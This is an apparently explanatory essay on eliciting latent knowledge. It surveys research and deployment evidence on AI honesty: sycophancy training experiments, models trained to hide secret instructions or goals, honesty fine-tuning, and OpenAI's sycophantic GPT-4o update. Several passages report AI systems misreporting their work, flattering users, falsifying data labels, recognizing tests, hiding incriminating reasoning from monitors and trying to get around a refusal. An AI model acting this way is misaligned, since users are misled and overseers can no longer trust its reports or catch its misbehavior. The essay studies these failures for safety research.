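| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved. They had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read. The hurried judges took no part in the training, so the models had not adapted to those particular people. The skeptic expects this kind of failure, where models become more persuasive without giving better answers.

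It is less clear that the models knew better. They had seven billion parameters and were answering hard questions, and Wen and colleagues did not check whether a model that chose the wrong option could have chosen the right one. The model may have believed its answer and learned to argue for it more persuasively. In that case people are still harmed, but the model isn't failing to report latent knowledge.

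The sycophancy experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* removes that doubt by using one-digit addition. The user proposes a sum, and the model says whether it is correct. If the sum is wrong, saying so earns 1 point and agreeing earns s points, where s is the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, s ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values of s are evenly spread, agreeing with every user earns as much on average as checking the arithmetic.

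The method adds a description of the evaluator's suggestibility to each training prompt. When the trained model is used, the prompt describes an evaluator with zero suggestibility, a value that never occurred in training. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way agreed with wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without the descriptions and 47.6% when the descriptions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the rewards. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, three of which did not reduce the sycophancy at all.

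A model can sometimes learn to discount bad feedback if it is told how bad the feedback is. But the experimenters computed every reward from the true sum and described each evaluator accurately. The SmartVault's owner would have to tell the AI how often an undetectable trick had fooled the people labeling the footage, which nobody knows.

### Questions that nobody labels

Clymer and collaborators came closer to Christiano's design in 2023. They trained reward models to judge which of two responses better follows an instruction, using one kind of question for training and another for testing, in 69 pairings. The true answers came from existing datasets. To separate cases where a model lacked the relevant knowledge from cases where it had the knowledge but didn't use it, they also trained a copy directly on the test questions and measured how much of the copy's performance the original achieved.

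For Meta's LLaMA-30B, the figure averaged 85% on shifts that look large to a person, such as from English to Spanish or from arithmetic to university mathematics. It averaged only 53%, about chance, on test sets where following the instruction conflicted with a shortcut such as agreeing with the user or repeating a common misconception. Larger models did better on the first group of tests but not on the second. The models seemed to have learned to prefer responses that resemble text from the internet. Techniques that read a model's internal activations helped little, and the best beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 8%.

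The first group of tests alone would have suggested that good judgment carries over to new questions, because the response that follows an instruction usually also looks like good writing. When the two were different responses, the models chose the one that looked like good writing. This is among the clearest early evidence for the skeptic, although the models are now old and were trained to judge responses rather than to answer questions.

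Other researchers have tried to do without human labels. They hope that truth is already so prominent in a pretrained model that a search for consistent answers will find it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model labels a set of questions, choosing labels that fit together logically and predict one another well, and is then fine-tuned on those labels. The researchers used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as a version trained on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code.

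*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other models' answers. The experimenters fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers, without showing it which were true, and it regained most of the accuracy it had lost. A 135-million-parameter model was enough to do the scoring, and this worked better than having a seven-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

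Both results support the optimistic view. If they held generally, the owner of the SmartVault could get a true report about a plan without understanding it, because the true answers would be the ones consistent with one another.

But false answers can also be consistent with each other. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test sets make such methods look better than they are, because truth is the most prominent difference between the answers in them. They built test sets where truth is not the most prominent difference. In one, the prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model, one right and one wrong solution to a school math problem and mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. In another, the model judged public statements that differed in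 both accuracy and political leaning.

The tested methods used either no labels or labels only from a much easier task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. They did worse on the math problems when the character's opinion was present. Most methods sorted the public statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. No method did reliably well, and combining several only partly helped.

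A search for consistent answers therefore finds whatever distinction stands out most to the model. What people would believe about the diamond might stand out more than what happened to it, and the search would then return a human simulator. The random character shows that this can happen even without sycophancy. However, Canavan and colleagues worked mainly with a small pretrained model and a very narrow set of labeled questions. Developers who train a model broadly to be honest might do better.

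### Models that know and deny

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Anthropic researchers Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility on five cases in which models definitely give false answers about things they know. They ruled out any training that required understanding the cases. They could train models to be honest in other contexts, but could not use examples of honest answers to the test questions or any knowledge of the right answers.

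| Case | What the model conceals | Why the researchers think it knows | Honesty with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Correct multiple-choice answers, when the user hints at misusing them | It answers correctly when the user asks neutrally | About 80% or more |
| Assigned role | Facts that its role gives it a reason to deny | It states them when it has no such role | About 80% or more |
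| Secret instruction | An encrypted instruction in its prompt | It follows the instruction | About 80% or more |
| Password | Solutions to math problems, unless the prompt has a password | It solves them when given the password | 58% of its unlocked performance |
| Hidden goal | A trained habit of exploiting flaws in the system that rewards it | Some unusual prompts lead it to describe the habit | The lowest of the five |

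The most successful training data came from thousands of invented system prompts that told a model to deceive. One ordered an assistant for car owners to play down dangerous faults. The model learned to say yes when asked whether it had such orders. This raised the average rate of honest answers in the five cases from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated material such as code helped much less, so the gain does not come only from the model forgetting how to lie.

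The secret instruction is the closest of the five to ELK. The model reads and obeys an instruction in a simple cipher, then denies having seen one. A supervisor who can't read the cipher can't tell whether the denial is true. Training on car faults and similar stories got the model to reveal the instruction, which is the kind of generalization the optimist predicts.

The methods did worst on the hidden goal, the case that matters most for auditing a model. The model answered honestly 36% of the time after honesty training, against 10% with prompting. Wang and colleagues can't say how much of the shortfall is dishonesty, because they are not sure how well the model knows its own goal. In the password case, the model might also believe its wrong solutions. When the researchers had it play the user and continue the conversation, it pointed out its own error in 77% of the wrong solutions, but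 it also found fault with 40% of the right ones.

They also tested the models without the honesty training described above, showing each one its own statements and asking whether they contained falsehoods. The models could usually tell, averaging 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of lies from true statements. Honesty training raised the average to 0.88. A model trained to tell a particular lie had evidently not learned to defend it in other conversations. This is encouraging about present models, but it also means these lies were easier to expose than consistent ones would be.

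Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, got a larger effect from much simpler training data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges built from school-level questions. In half of them, the model gave a false answer and, when asked whether it was true, admitted that it was false. In the other half, it gave a correct answer and confirmed it. None of the data concerned goals or secrets.

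They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective and orders not to disclose it. In one task, the model acted as a tutor and had to slip the student a suspicious link. When the researchers asked afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The retrained model admitted it almost every time, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Under further questioning, the retrained model revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

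A variation on this experiment matters more for ELK than the main result. The researchers collected very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, so its beliefs differed from the truth. Training it to call that answer true, matching its belief, brought back most of the effect, while training it to call the answer false, matching the facts, largely eliminated the effect. Accurate labels that contradict the model's beliefs seem to teach it something other than reporting those beliefs.

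This matters because supervisors who know less than their model will give labels that contradict its beliefs whenever they are fooled. The experiment suggests that excluding such labels could matter more than adding correct ones, but supervisors can exclude them only if they know what the model believes. Li and colleagues found out what GPT-4.1 believed by asking it the same question ten times.

Another reason for caution is that the secret objective was written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat text it had just read. A goal acquired in training might be harder to put into words. The retrained model also followed system prompts less often in general when a user contradicted them, 61% of the time instead of 72%. Some of its frankness may therefore come from disobeying the instruction to keep quiet, although the researchers think this is unlikely to be the main cause.

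What the judge of the report can see determines whether training of this kind, including OpenAI's confessions, teaches a model to consult what it knows. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which describes a related method, explains that if someone who sees only the model's output could have written the training label, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to predict what that person would write. To prevent this, the researchers had a second model write the labels. It saw both a biased prompt and an unbiased one, and knew which response came from which, so the labels contained information that an outside reviewer would lack. Likewise, a confession is weak evidence that the model is reporting what it knows if a careful reader of the finished work could have written it.

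Experimenters had arranged the dishonesty in all these cases except two of Anthropic's. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies dishonesty that the experimenters did not arrange. Chinese developers train their open models to avoid politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. When asked about these topics, the models often refuse or state falsehoods, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge.

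The researchers chose 90 questions on such topics and collected over 1,500 facts that good answers would contain. They took these facts from GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor them, kept only those that came up repeatedly, and had another model verify them. Then they fine-tuned two models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family on general honesty data that was similar to Anthropic's and contained nothing about the censored topics. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it. The extra facts can't have come from the training data, so the model must have known them already.

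Ordinary chat examples also made the models more truthful, though by less. Filling the prompt with unrelated questions and answers helped too. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some techniques work mainly by weakening a model's ability to withhold information. Honesty training probably does this and also makes the model more honest, but the experiment can't show how much each effect contributes. No technique removed all the false statements.

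These experiments support the optimist more strongly than sycophancy does. Honesty training on ordinary topics carried over to encrypted instructions, secret objectives and censored history, though it covered none of them. The skeptic can point out that it carried over only in part, and least well to the objectives a model was trained to pursue. A 65% average would not protect the diamond if an AI searched for the plan with the highest rating.

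### Staged ignorance

In each of these experiments, the experimenters knew the answers but withheld them from the supervisors or the training data. They needed the answers to measure anything, but the artificial setup affects what the results can establish.

The known answers influenced which methods the researchers reported. Wang and colleagues tried many techniques and could see which did best. Casademunt and colleagues tuned theirs on ten further questions with known answers. Even a few label-free methods used the answers. These methods find a line in the model's activations that separates true from false statements, but they don't show which end is true, so Canavan and colleagues picked the end that scored better. If nobody could check the answers, none of this would be possible, and a developer would have to trust that the technique that did best on known answers was also best on unknown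 ones.

The choice of cases introduces a more serious bias. To show that a model knew something it had denied, the researchers relied on the model stating it elsewhere, either when given the password, when not under pressure, or in an occasional uncensored attempt. The encrypted instruction is a partial exception, since the model showed its knowledge by obeying. Such tests can't include knowledge that a model uses but never puts into words, so they select knowledge that is already in human terms and leave out ontology mismatch.

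Success may not show that the model is reporting its own knowledge. A model that passes Christiano's test by correctly describing the tone of French sentences might be translating what it knows, or it might be saying what a French speaker would say, having read thousands of them. The censored models could likewise answer as a historian would. Christiano's main concern about the design was this kind of imitation. Honest answers about French resemble pretraining text and convincing nonsense does not, so honesty may be unusually easy to learn there. That advantage would disappear on questions no person has ever known the answer to.

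Dishonesty that experimenters create on purpose may also differ from dishonesty that arises by itself. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had recognized flawed code almost perfectly in a model other researchers had trained to write it. On their own models, whose misleading answers nobody had intended, the detector did no better than chance. Part of the reason may be that their models did not know they were wrong, but a developer relying on it would still have had no warning.

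These limits weaken the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. A method that fails when the knowledge is in plain words and the experimenters have chosen the cases is unlikely to succeed when neither is true, so the failures that Canavan and Clymer found are substantial evidence, at least against the methods they tried. The successes came without the difficulty that worries ARC. They can still raise confidence in a method, but the theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved about perfect feedback means that they can't guarantee it works.

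As a partial solution, Christiano suggested taking a system that had learned to play Go, or the video game StarCraft, without reading anything about the game, and training it to answer questions in English about its positions. Supervisors might teach it to say which stones are under threat, then ask whether a group of stones will survive or what move it expects from its opponent. The system could not have copied these answers from human commentary. If it played better than any person, no supervisor could judge the answers, but the experimenters could check them by playing on to see whether the group survived, and by comparing the move it named with the move it had planned for. None of the experiments described here has done this.

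## Sycophancy and other dishonesty in deployed models

The researchers who reduced sycophancy in the laboratory chose the model and the test in advance, but a product developer has to keep sycophancy down through repeated updates while also trying to make the model more accurate, capable and popular. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it obviously sycophantic. The company then published two accounts of what went wrong.

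### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), one user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication.

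OpenAI trains its chat models by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Others concerned fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

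Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a new signal from users' feedback buttons gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Only the weights differ between the two cases, and the new signal may still be useful on most questions.

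In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Small open models seem to have learned most of their sycophancy by imitating examples, so this episode suggests that user approval can matter more in a commercial product. But OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the feedback buttons, and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

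The company ran four kinds of check before a release, and three were relevant to the model's manner. It tested the model on fixed sets of questions, including some about personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared ratings and usage of two versions among a small number of users, and those users seemed to like the model. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some felt that its behavior was slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The fourth check, for safety, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

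None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to choose between trusting good test results and heeding a few testers' unease, and it trusted the results. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, considered this the biggest mistake.

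By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgment. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected users to notice little difference.

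OpenAI dealt with the sycophancy within days of recognizing it, which fits the view that developers can correct failures they can see. But it did so by restoring an older model, which would have worked whether or not honesty carries over to questions that people can't check. The rollback shows that a developer can undo a bad update, but it doesn't show that training can instill honesty.

The skeptic assumes that raters who know what to look for can recognize sycophancy, but in this case nobody had asked raters to look for it. The users in the A/B test saw sycophantic replies and liked them, perhaps because people are worse at recognizing flattery directed at themselves. The failure was discovered because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, some of whom posted screenshots. A false answer that looked ordinary to every user would have produced no screenshots, and it would have been a success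 by the A/B test's standard.

### Measurements of sycophancy since GPT-4o

OpenAI reported that sycophancy in ChatGPT conversations was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users with GPT-5, released in August 2025, than with GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page that collects benchmark results, marks the figures as preliminary. They are also relative, so a fall from 10% of conversations to 3.1% and a fall from 1% to 0.31% would both be reported as 69%.

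The trend is harder to follow in a later system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's safety. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model misreports its work or gets around restrictions, but the table of contents lists no tests for sycophancy. The closest evidence comes from simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, in which GPT-6 Astra broke OpenAI's policies less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though a model can follow those policies and still overpraise a business plan.

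OpenAI was still working on flattery on October 29, 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on OpenAI's health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder set from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI published no comparative figures to support its claim that the new version flatters less.

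This does not prove that reducing flattery made the model less accurate. Its answers to health questions also became about 12% shorter, and OpenAI may have changed other things. The errors may also be honest mistakes. Still, users would notice a drier tone at once but might never notice an additional wrong fact.

Anthropic tracks sycophancy in an automated audit that puts its models through thousands of simulated scenarios. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hallucinated (stated invented things as fact) markedly less. "Wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had become slightly more common. Some of those replies would score as improvements on a test that measured only sycophancy.

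Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims the best scores of any model so far on this audit. The audit covers many behaviors, so the model may not have the best score on sycophancy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's results on user wellbeing, bias and integrity as broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5, which suggests that any recent gains in how it treats users were modest.

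The developers made all of these measurements themselves. Independent researchers have tested sycophancy more openly, but in 2026 they worked mostly with small open models. The finished models that Yang and colleagues tested still usually sided with the user's stated opinion, so sycophancy remains common in some released models. These results can't show how common it is in ChatGPT or Claude. Rates also depend heavily on how the user words a claim, as UK AISI's results showed, so different tests are hard to compare.

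### Claims about work the user did not see

A user who asks a model to run a calculation, search the web or repair a program often sees only the model's report of what it did. False reports are harder to catch than flattery, because the user would have to redo the work or read a log. OpenAI includes them in its alignment tests because a model that misrepresents its work is harder to supervise.

OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025 that reasons at length before answering, became known for false reports of its own actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, tested an early version that could not run code. The model often said it had run code anyway, and when a user questioned a result, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. The researchers suggested that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier in the conversation, so when asked how it had reached an answer, it had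 to make up a plausible account. It may therefore not have known how it got the answer, but it presumably knew that it had no laptop.

In the same year, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic's researchers came away somewhat concerned about sycophancy in every model except o3. So o3, which flattered least in that comparison, was also a model that claimed to have done work it had not done. This is a single case, and the evidence for the two behaviors comes from different tests, but it shows that a model can have a low sycophancy rate and still have a serious habit of false reporting.

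An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, invented search results that it knew the user could not verify. This is closer to ELK than the o3 case because the model knew it had found no such results and took into account what the user could see, as a human simulator does. Anthropic examined sycophancy, sabotage and awareness of tests before releasing the finished model. A single example from an unfinished version does not show how often the released model did this, if at all.

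Models have since become better at admitting when they lack a tool or necessary material. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, notes that when earlier models lacked a tool, they often made up commands and results as if a real system had run them. Mythos Preview instead said that it didn't have the tool and offered an alternative. When a prompt left out necessary material, it responded honestly 93.8% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model. On MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, it only matched the previous best of 95.4%.

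OpenAI tests for similar behavior by giving a model a task that normally requires a web search, with the search tool broken, and checking whether the final answer admits that the tool didn't work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it 77.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 1.6%. The gap OpenAI first published was about ten to one, and it grew to nearly fifty to one after a slight revision to the test, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the exact test. On coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into false claims, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions that its products use to discourage such behavior.

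Some of these gains may reflect a broader improvement. OpenAI built two other tests only after it had finished training Astra. In one, a second AI system refuses permission for an action and tells the model not to attempt anything similar. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of trials and Astra in none. Good behavior therefore spread to a test Astra had not trained on, as the optimist would hope. However, the experimenters could see every violation in the log, and the test concerned obedience more than truthful reporting.

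On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done.

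According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the same model had become less likely to stop before completing a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping a model within its permissions with letting it push through obstacles. A model that learns to finish more often may also learn to say it has finished when it hasn't, but OpenAI had not yet found the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate and then train the same base model further, with rewards for correct behavior. That plan will work only if OpenAI can tell correct reports from false ones.

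The problem appeared again, apparently in a milder form, in the models that OpenAI did release. In November 2026, thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Every sentence of such a report can be true, so a reader would have to know what was left out to notice the problem.

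### Whether flattery has fallen further than false reports

The available figures only partly support the claim that developers have fixed visible flattery but not the false claims that users can't detect. The table gives failure rates, with Anthropic's scores subtracted from 100.

| Behavior | Earlier model | Later model | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in ChatGPT conversations | GPT-4o: no rate given | GPT-5: 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users | OpenAI |
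| Not admitting that the search tool is broken | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 1.6% | OpenAI |
| Falsifying data labels in a simulated research task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.17% | Apollo Research |
| Answering as if missing material were present | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 19.2% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6.2% | Anthropic |
| Contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5: 4.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 4.6% | Anthropic |

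The largest measured reductions are in false reports and falsified data rather than flattery. Where developers had a test for a false claim, they often made it much rarer, though OpenAI lost some of that gain in GPT-6.1 Astra and again in GPT-6.2. Flattery has not caused a comparable withdrawal since GPT-4o. But recent numbers on flattery are fewer, and none cover the update that OpenAI presented as less flattering, so flattery could have increased again without the change appearing in any published table.

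These false claims also differ from the uncheckable questions of ELK because the developer could check them. The user could not easily tell that the search tool was broken, but OpenAI had broken it and could grade every answer. In the SmartVault example, nobody has a log that shows where the diamond is. The deployed cases are therefore evidence about how models behave when the developer knows the truth and the user does not. Developers seem able to improve that behavior by training on it, which both the optimist and the skeptic would expect.

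Some claims are closer to the hard case because only specialists can judge them. Anthropic asked teams of experts to use Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological problems. It concluded, as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that the model overestimated how novel its ideas were and cited literature that was only loosely relevant. Anthropic described these failures as subtle yet pervasive and treated them as poor judgment, and nothing in the quoted passage indicates that the model knew better. Someone without the experts' training would probably have believed the claims of novelty.

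### Tests that models recognize and failures that nobody reports

Each new model differs from the last in many ways, so it is rarely clear which change lowered the rate of dishonesty. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra ranged from the makeup of the pretraining data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. If Astra is more honest, it may have learned a general habit of honesty, or it may have been trained on many cases similar to the tests. It was similarly hard to tell which change was responsible in the GPT-4o update, where several changes that looked harmless resulted in a more sycophantic model.

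The models also increasingly recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies AI deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though in some follow-up conversations it repeated false claims or withheld a correction. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation in 41% of samples, or 51% at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

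OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and letting each model continue from the same point. Astra drew 34 serious flags for misaligned behavior and Sol drew 73. Minor flags, which include overstated confidence and false claims of success, fell from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these replays and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags. This is better evidence than a staged test, although a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

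The flags are less reliable than they were. OpenAI's monitor relied on the model's written reasoning to detect misbehavior, and the company found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be misbehavior that the monitor missed. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The company had seen no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and it expected serious misconduct to usually be visible in the model's actions.

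A model may make a false statement without taking any action that reveals it. A log can show that a model did not run a test it claims to have run, but if the model says a design is safe when it has reason to think otherwise, the log may contain only that statement. People discovered the problems with the GPT-4o update because users complained, those with o3 because testers pressed it for details, and those with GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI could compare its reports with its actions. A false answer of the SmartVault kind would not have been caught in any of these ways, and it would count as a success in every rate quoted here.

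## What research each view recommends

An optimist about generalization, an optimist about scalable oversight and a skeptic would each recommend different work to a new researcher. None of them would drop the others' work entirely, so they disagree mostly about how much effort each kind of work should get. An easy fix for sycophancy matters for research only if it changes how that effort is divided.

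### Training honesty and testing how far it spreads

Optimists about generalization would build on the experiments in which honesty training on ordinary topics got models to reveal encrypted instructions and secret objectives. They would widen the range of topics, keep whole kinds of questions out of the training data, and measure how honestly the model answers those questions. They would also vary details of training that don't affect how capable the model becomes, such as the order of the examples, to learn which details change its behavior on unfamiliar questions.

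In his 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls this a promising set of bets, but he thinks they are likely to succeed or fail together. A very capable model might learn to do whatever training rewards, no matter how developers arrange the details, and then none of these adjustments would make it honest.

Optimists also need better tests, because in most existing ones the experimenters arranged the dishonesty. One researcher has proposed looking for problems that arise on their own in current models and probably have the same cause as the feared future one. For ELK, the proposed stand-in is faithfulness, meaning whether the model used what it represents internally to produce its answer. A correct answer can be unfaithful if the model only imitated people who knew it. The researcher warned that such studies can reveal problems more easily than rule them out, since stronger systems may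 fail in ways that current ones don't.

Some optimists would leave the remaining research until failures appear. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention*, an issue of an alignment research newsletter, summarizes conversations with four researchers who expected AI safety to be solved "by default". They thought that more evidence about powerful systems would help people understand the problem, and that the wider machine-learning community would then try to fix it. OpenAI's quick reversal of the GPT-4o update fits this expectation. But the approach depends on someone noticing the failure, which may never happen with questions whose answers people can't check.

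### Helping people judge

Optimists about scalable oversight would work on helping people judge AI answers. Christiano and colleagues mention two methods. In debate, AIs argue for opposing answers before a human judge. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones. Both methods break a task into pieces that a person can follow. Developers would later have the systems trained this way work on aligning stronger ones.

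An obvious experiment is to repeat Wen and colleagues' study, in which training made wrong answers more convincing to hurried judges, but give the judges AI help. Researchers could then make the questions harder until the help stopped working. Nobody knows where that point is. Christiano says that even optimists about such methods usually expect them to fail eventually, when an assistant points out a harmful action and the judges can't tell whether the threat is real or a false alarm.

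Sycophancy matters more directly to this program than to ELK, because an assistant that sides with the judge can't correct the judge's mistakes. A developer who plans to rely on AI help should want to remove sycophancy for that reason alone, whatever removing it shows about questions that can't be checked.

ARC's own work includes a concrete version of the plan to hand later problems to weaker, trustworthy systems. David Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, describes it in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A trusted model checks the actions of a stronger, untrusted one. Because the trusted model gets much longer to think, it might reliably recognize a catastrophic action, but checking every action this way would cost too much. ARC thought someone might build such a checker, but it assumed one mainly to make its theoretical problems easier.

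Finding a new alignment method is harder than checking actions. In the debate about OpenAI's confessions, one participant argued that if human-level AIs could greatly advance this research, human researchers would have made more progress by now. That argument doesn't account for how many copies of an AI could work at once, or how fast. Christiano worries instead that AI research on concepts and strategy may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, so people would have to evaluate it when they had little attention to spare.

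### Preparing for dishonesty on uncheckable questions

Skeptics who discount the evidence from sycophancy would put more people on worst-case theory. They would also try to read what a model knows from its internal activations, without relying on its answers. Their method would need to pass tests like Canavan and colleagues', where something other than truth stands out most. The most ambitious research of this kind seeks an explanation of a network good enough to train against, and Christiano considers it close to ARC's own research.

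The skeptic would also prioritize experiments with deliberately uninformed supervisors. Existing versions could be stricter, because experimenters usually saw the scores while choosing among techniques. One group of researchers could choose and tune a method without seeing any answers to the held-out questions, and a second group could keep the answers and grade the method once. This design would suit Christiano's untried experiment with a superhuman Go player.

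Christiano and colleagues argue that theory helps even if nobody finds a worst-case solution. Researchers can learn what to measure from counterexamples. In one of ARC's, a reporter translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates people for the rest, which is a reason to test honesty on each subject and not rely on a good average. Theory also supplies methods to try quickly if existing ones start to fail, such as checking whether reports of tampering coincide suspiciously often. Developers who knew where ELK fails would also know how far to trust debate and similar methods. And if AIs are to do the remaining research, people who have already worked on it will be better able to delegate it and check the results.

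There is still little evidence for these benefits. The honesty experiments with the largest effects used ordinary fine-tuning, not ARC's penalties. ARC's analysis has been more useful for finding weaknesses in advance. For example, ARC objected to training under evaluators of varying quality four years before *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tried a similar method on language models.

Many people would do both kinds of work. Another participant in the confessions debate noted that the ELK problem was framed around worst-case solutions, and thought it was also worth looking for methods that help on the margin or could control roughly human-level AIs. Christiano now holds a version of this position. He thinks the large majority of alignment research should build scientific understanding, with a little effort going to the most promising ideas for fundamentally new methods. He says he underrated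 scientific understanding in 2016.

### ARC's forecasts and what followed

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress toward either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their whole picture. One reason for hope was that several of their penalties seemed to favor the direct translator over the human simulator in the simplest version of the counterexample. They had at first thought that finding any training objective that did this was the core difficulty, and they were no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental difficulty at all.

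The prize contest in early 2022 produced new ideas and counterexamples, but no solution. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then changed its approach to ELK to what it describes as a search for the "reason" behind particular correlations in a model's output. Suppose the vault's camera shows a diamond at noon and again at one o'clock. Normally the two images match because the diamond has stayed where it was. If a thief has taped a photograph over the lens, they still match, but for a different reason. A method that could detect this change might raise an alarm without translating the predictor's knowledge into human terms, so designers would not have to ensure that training produced a translator rather than a simulator. ARC calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. It grew out of the 2021 work, in which the reporter only had to distinguish a scene's ordinary history from other histories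 that would look the same on camera.

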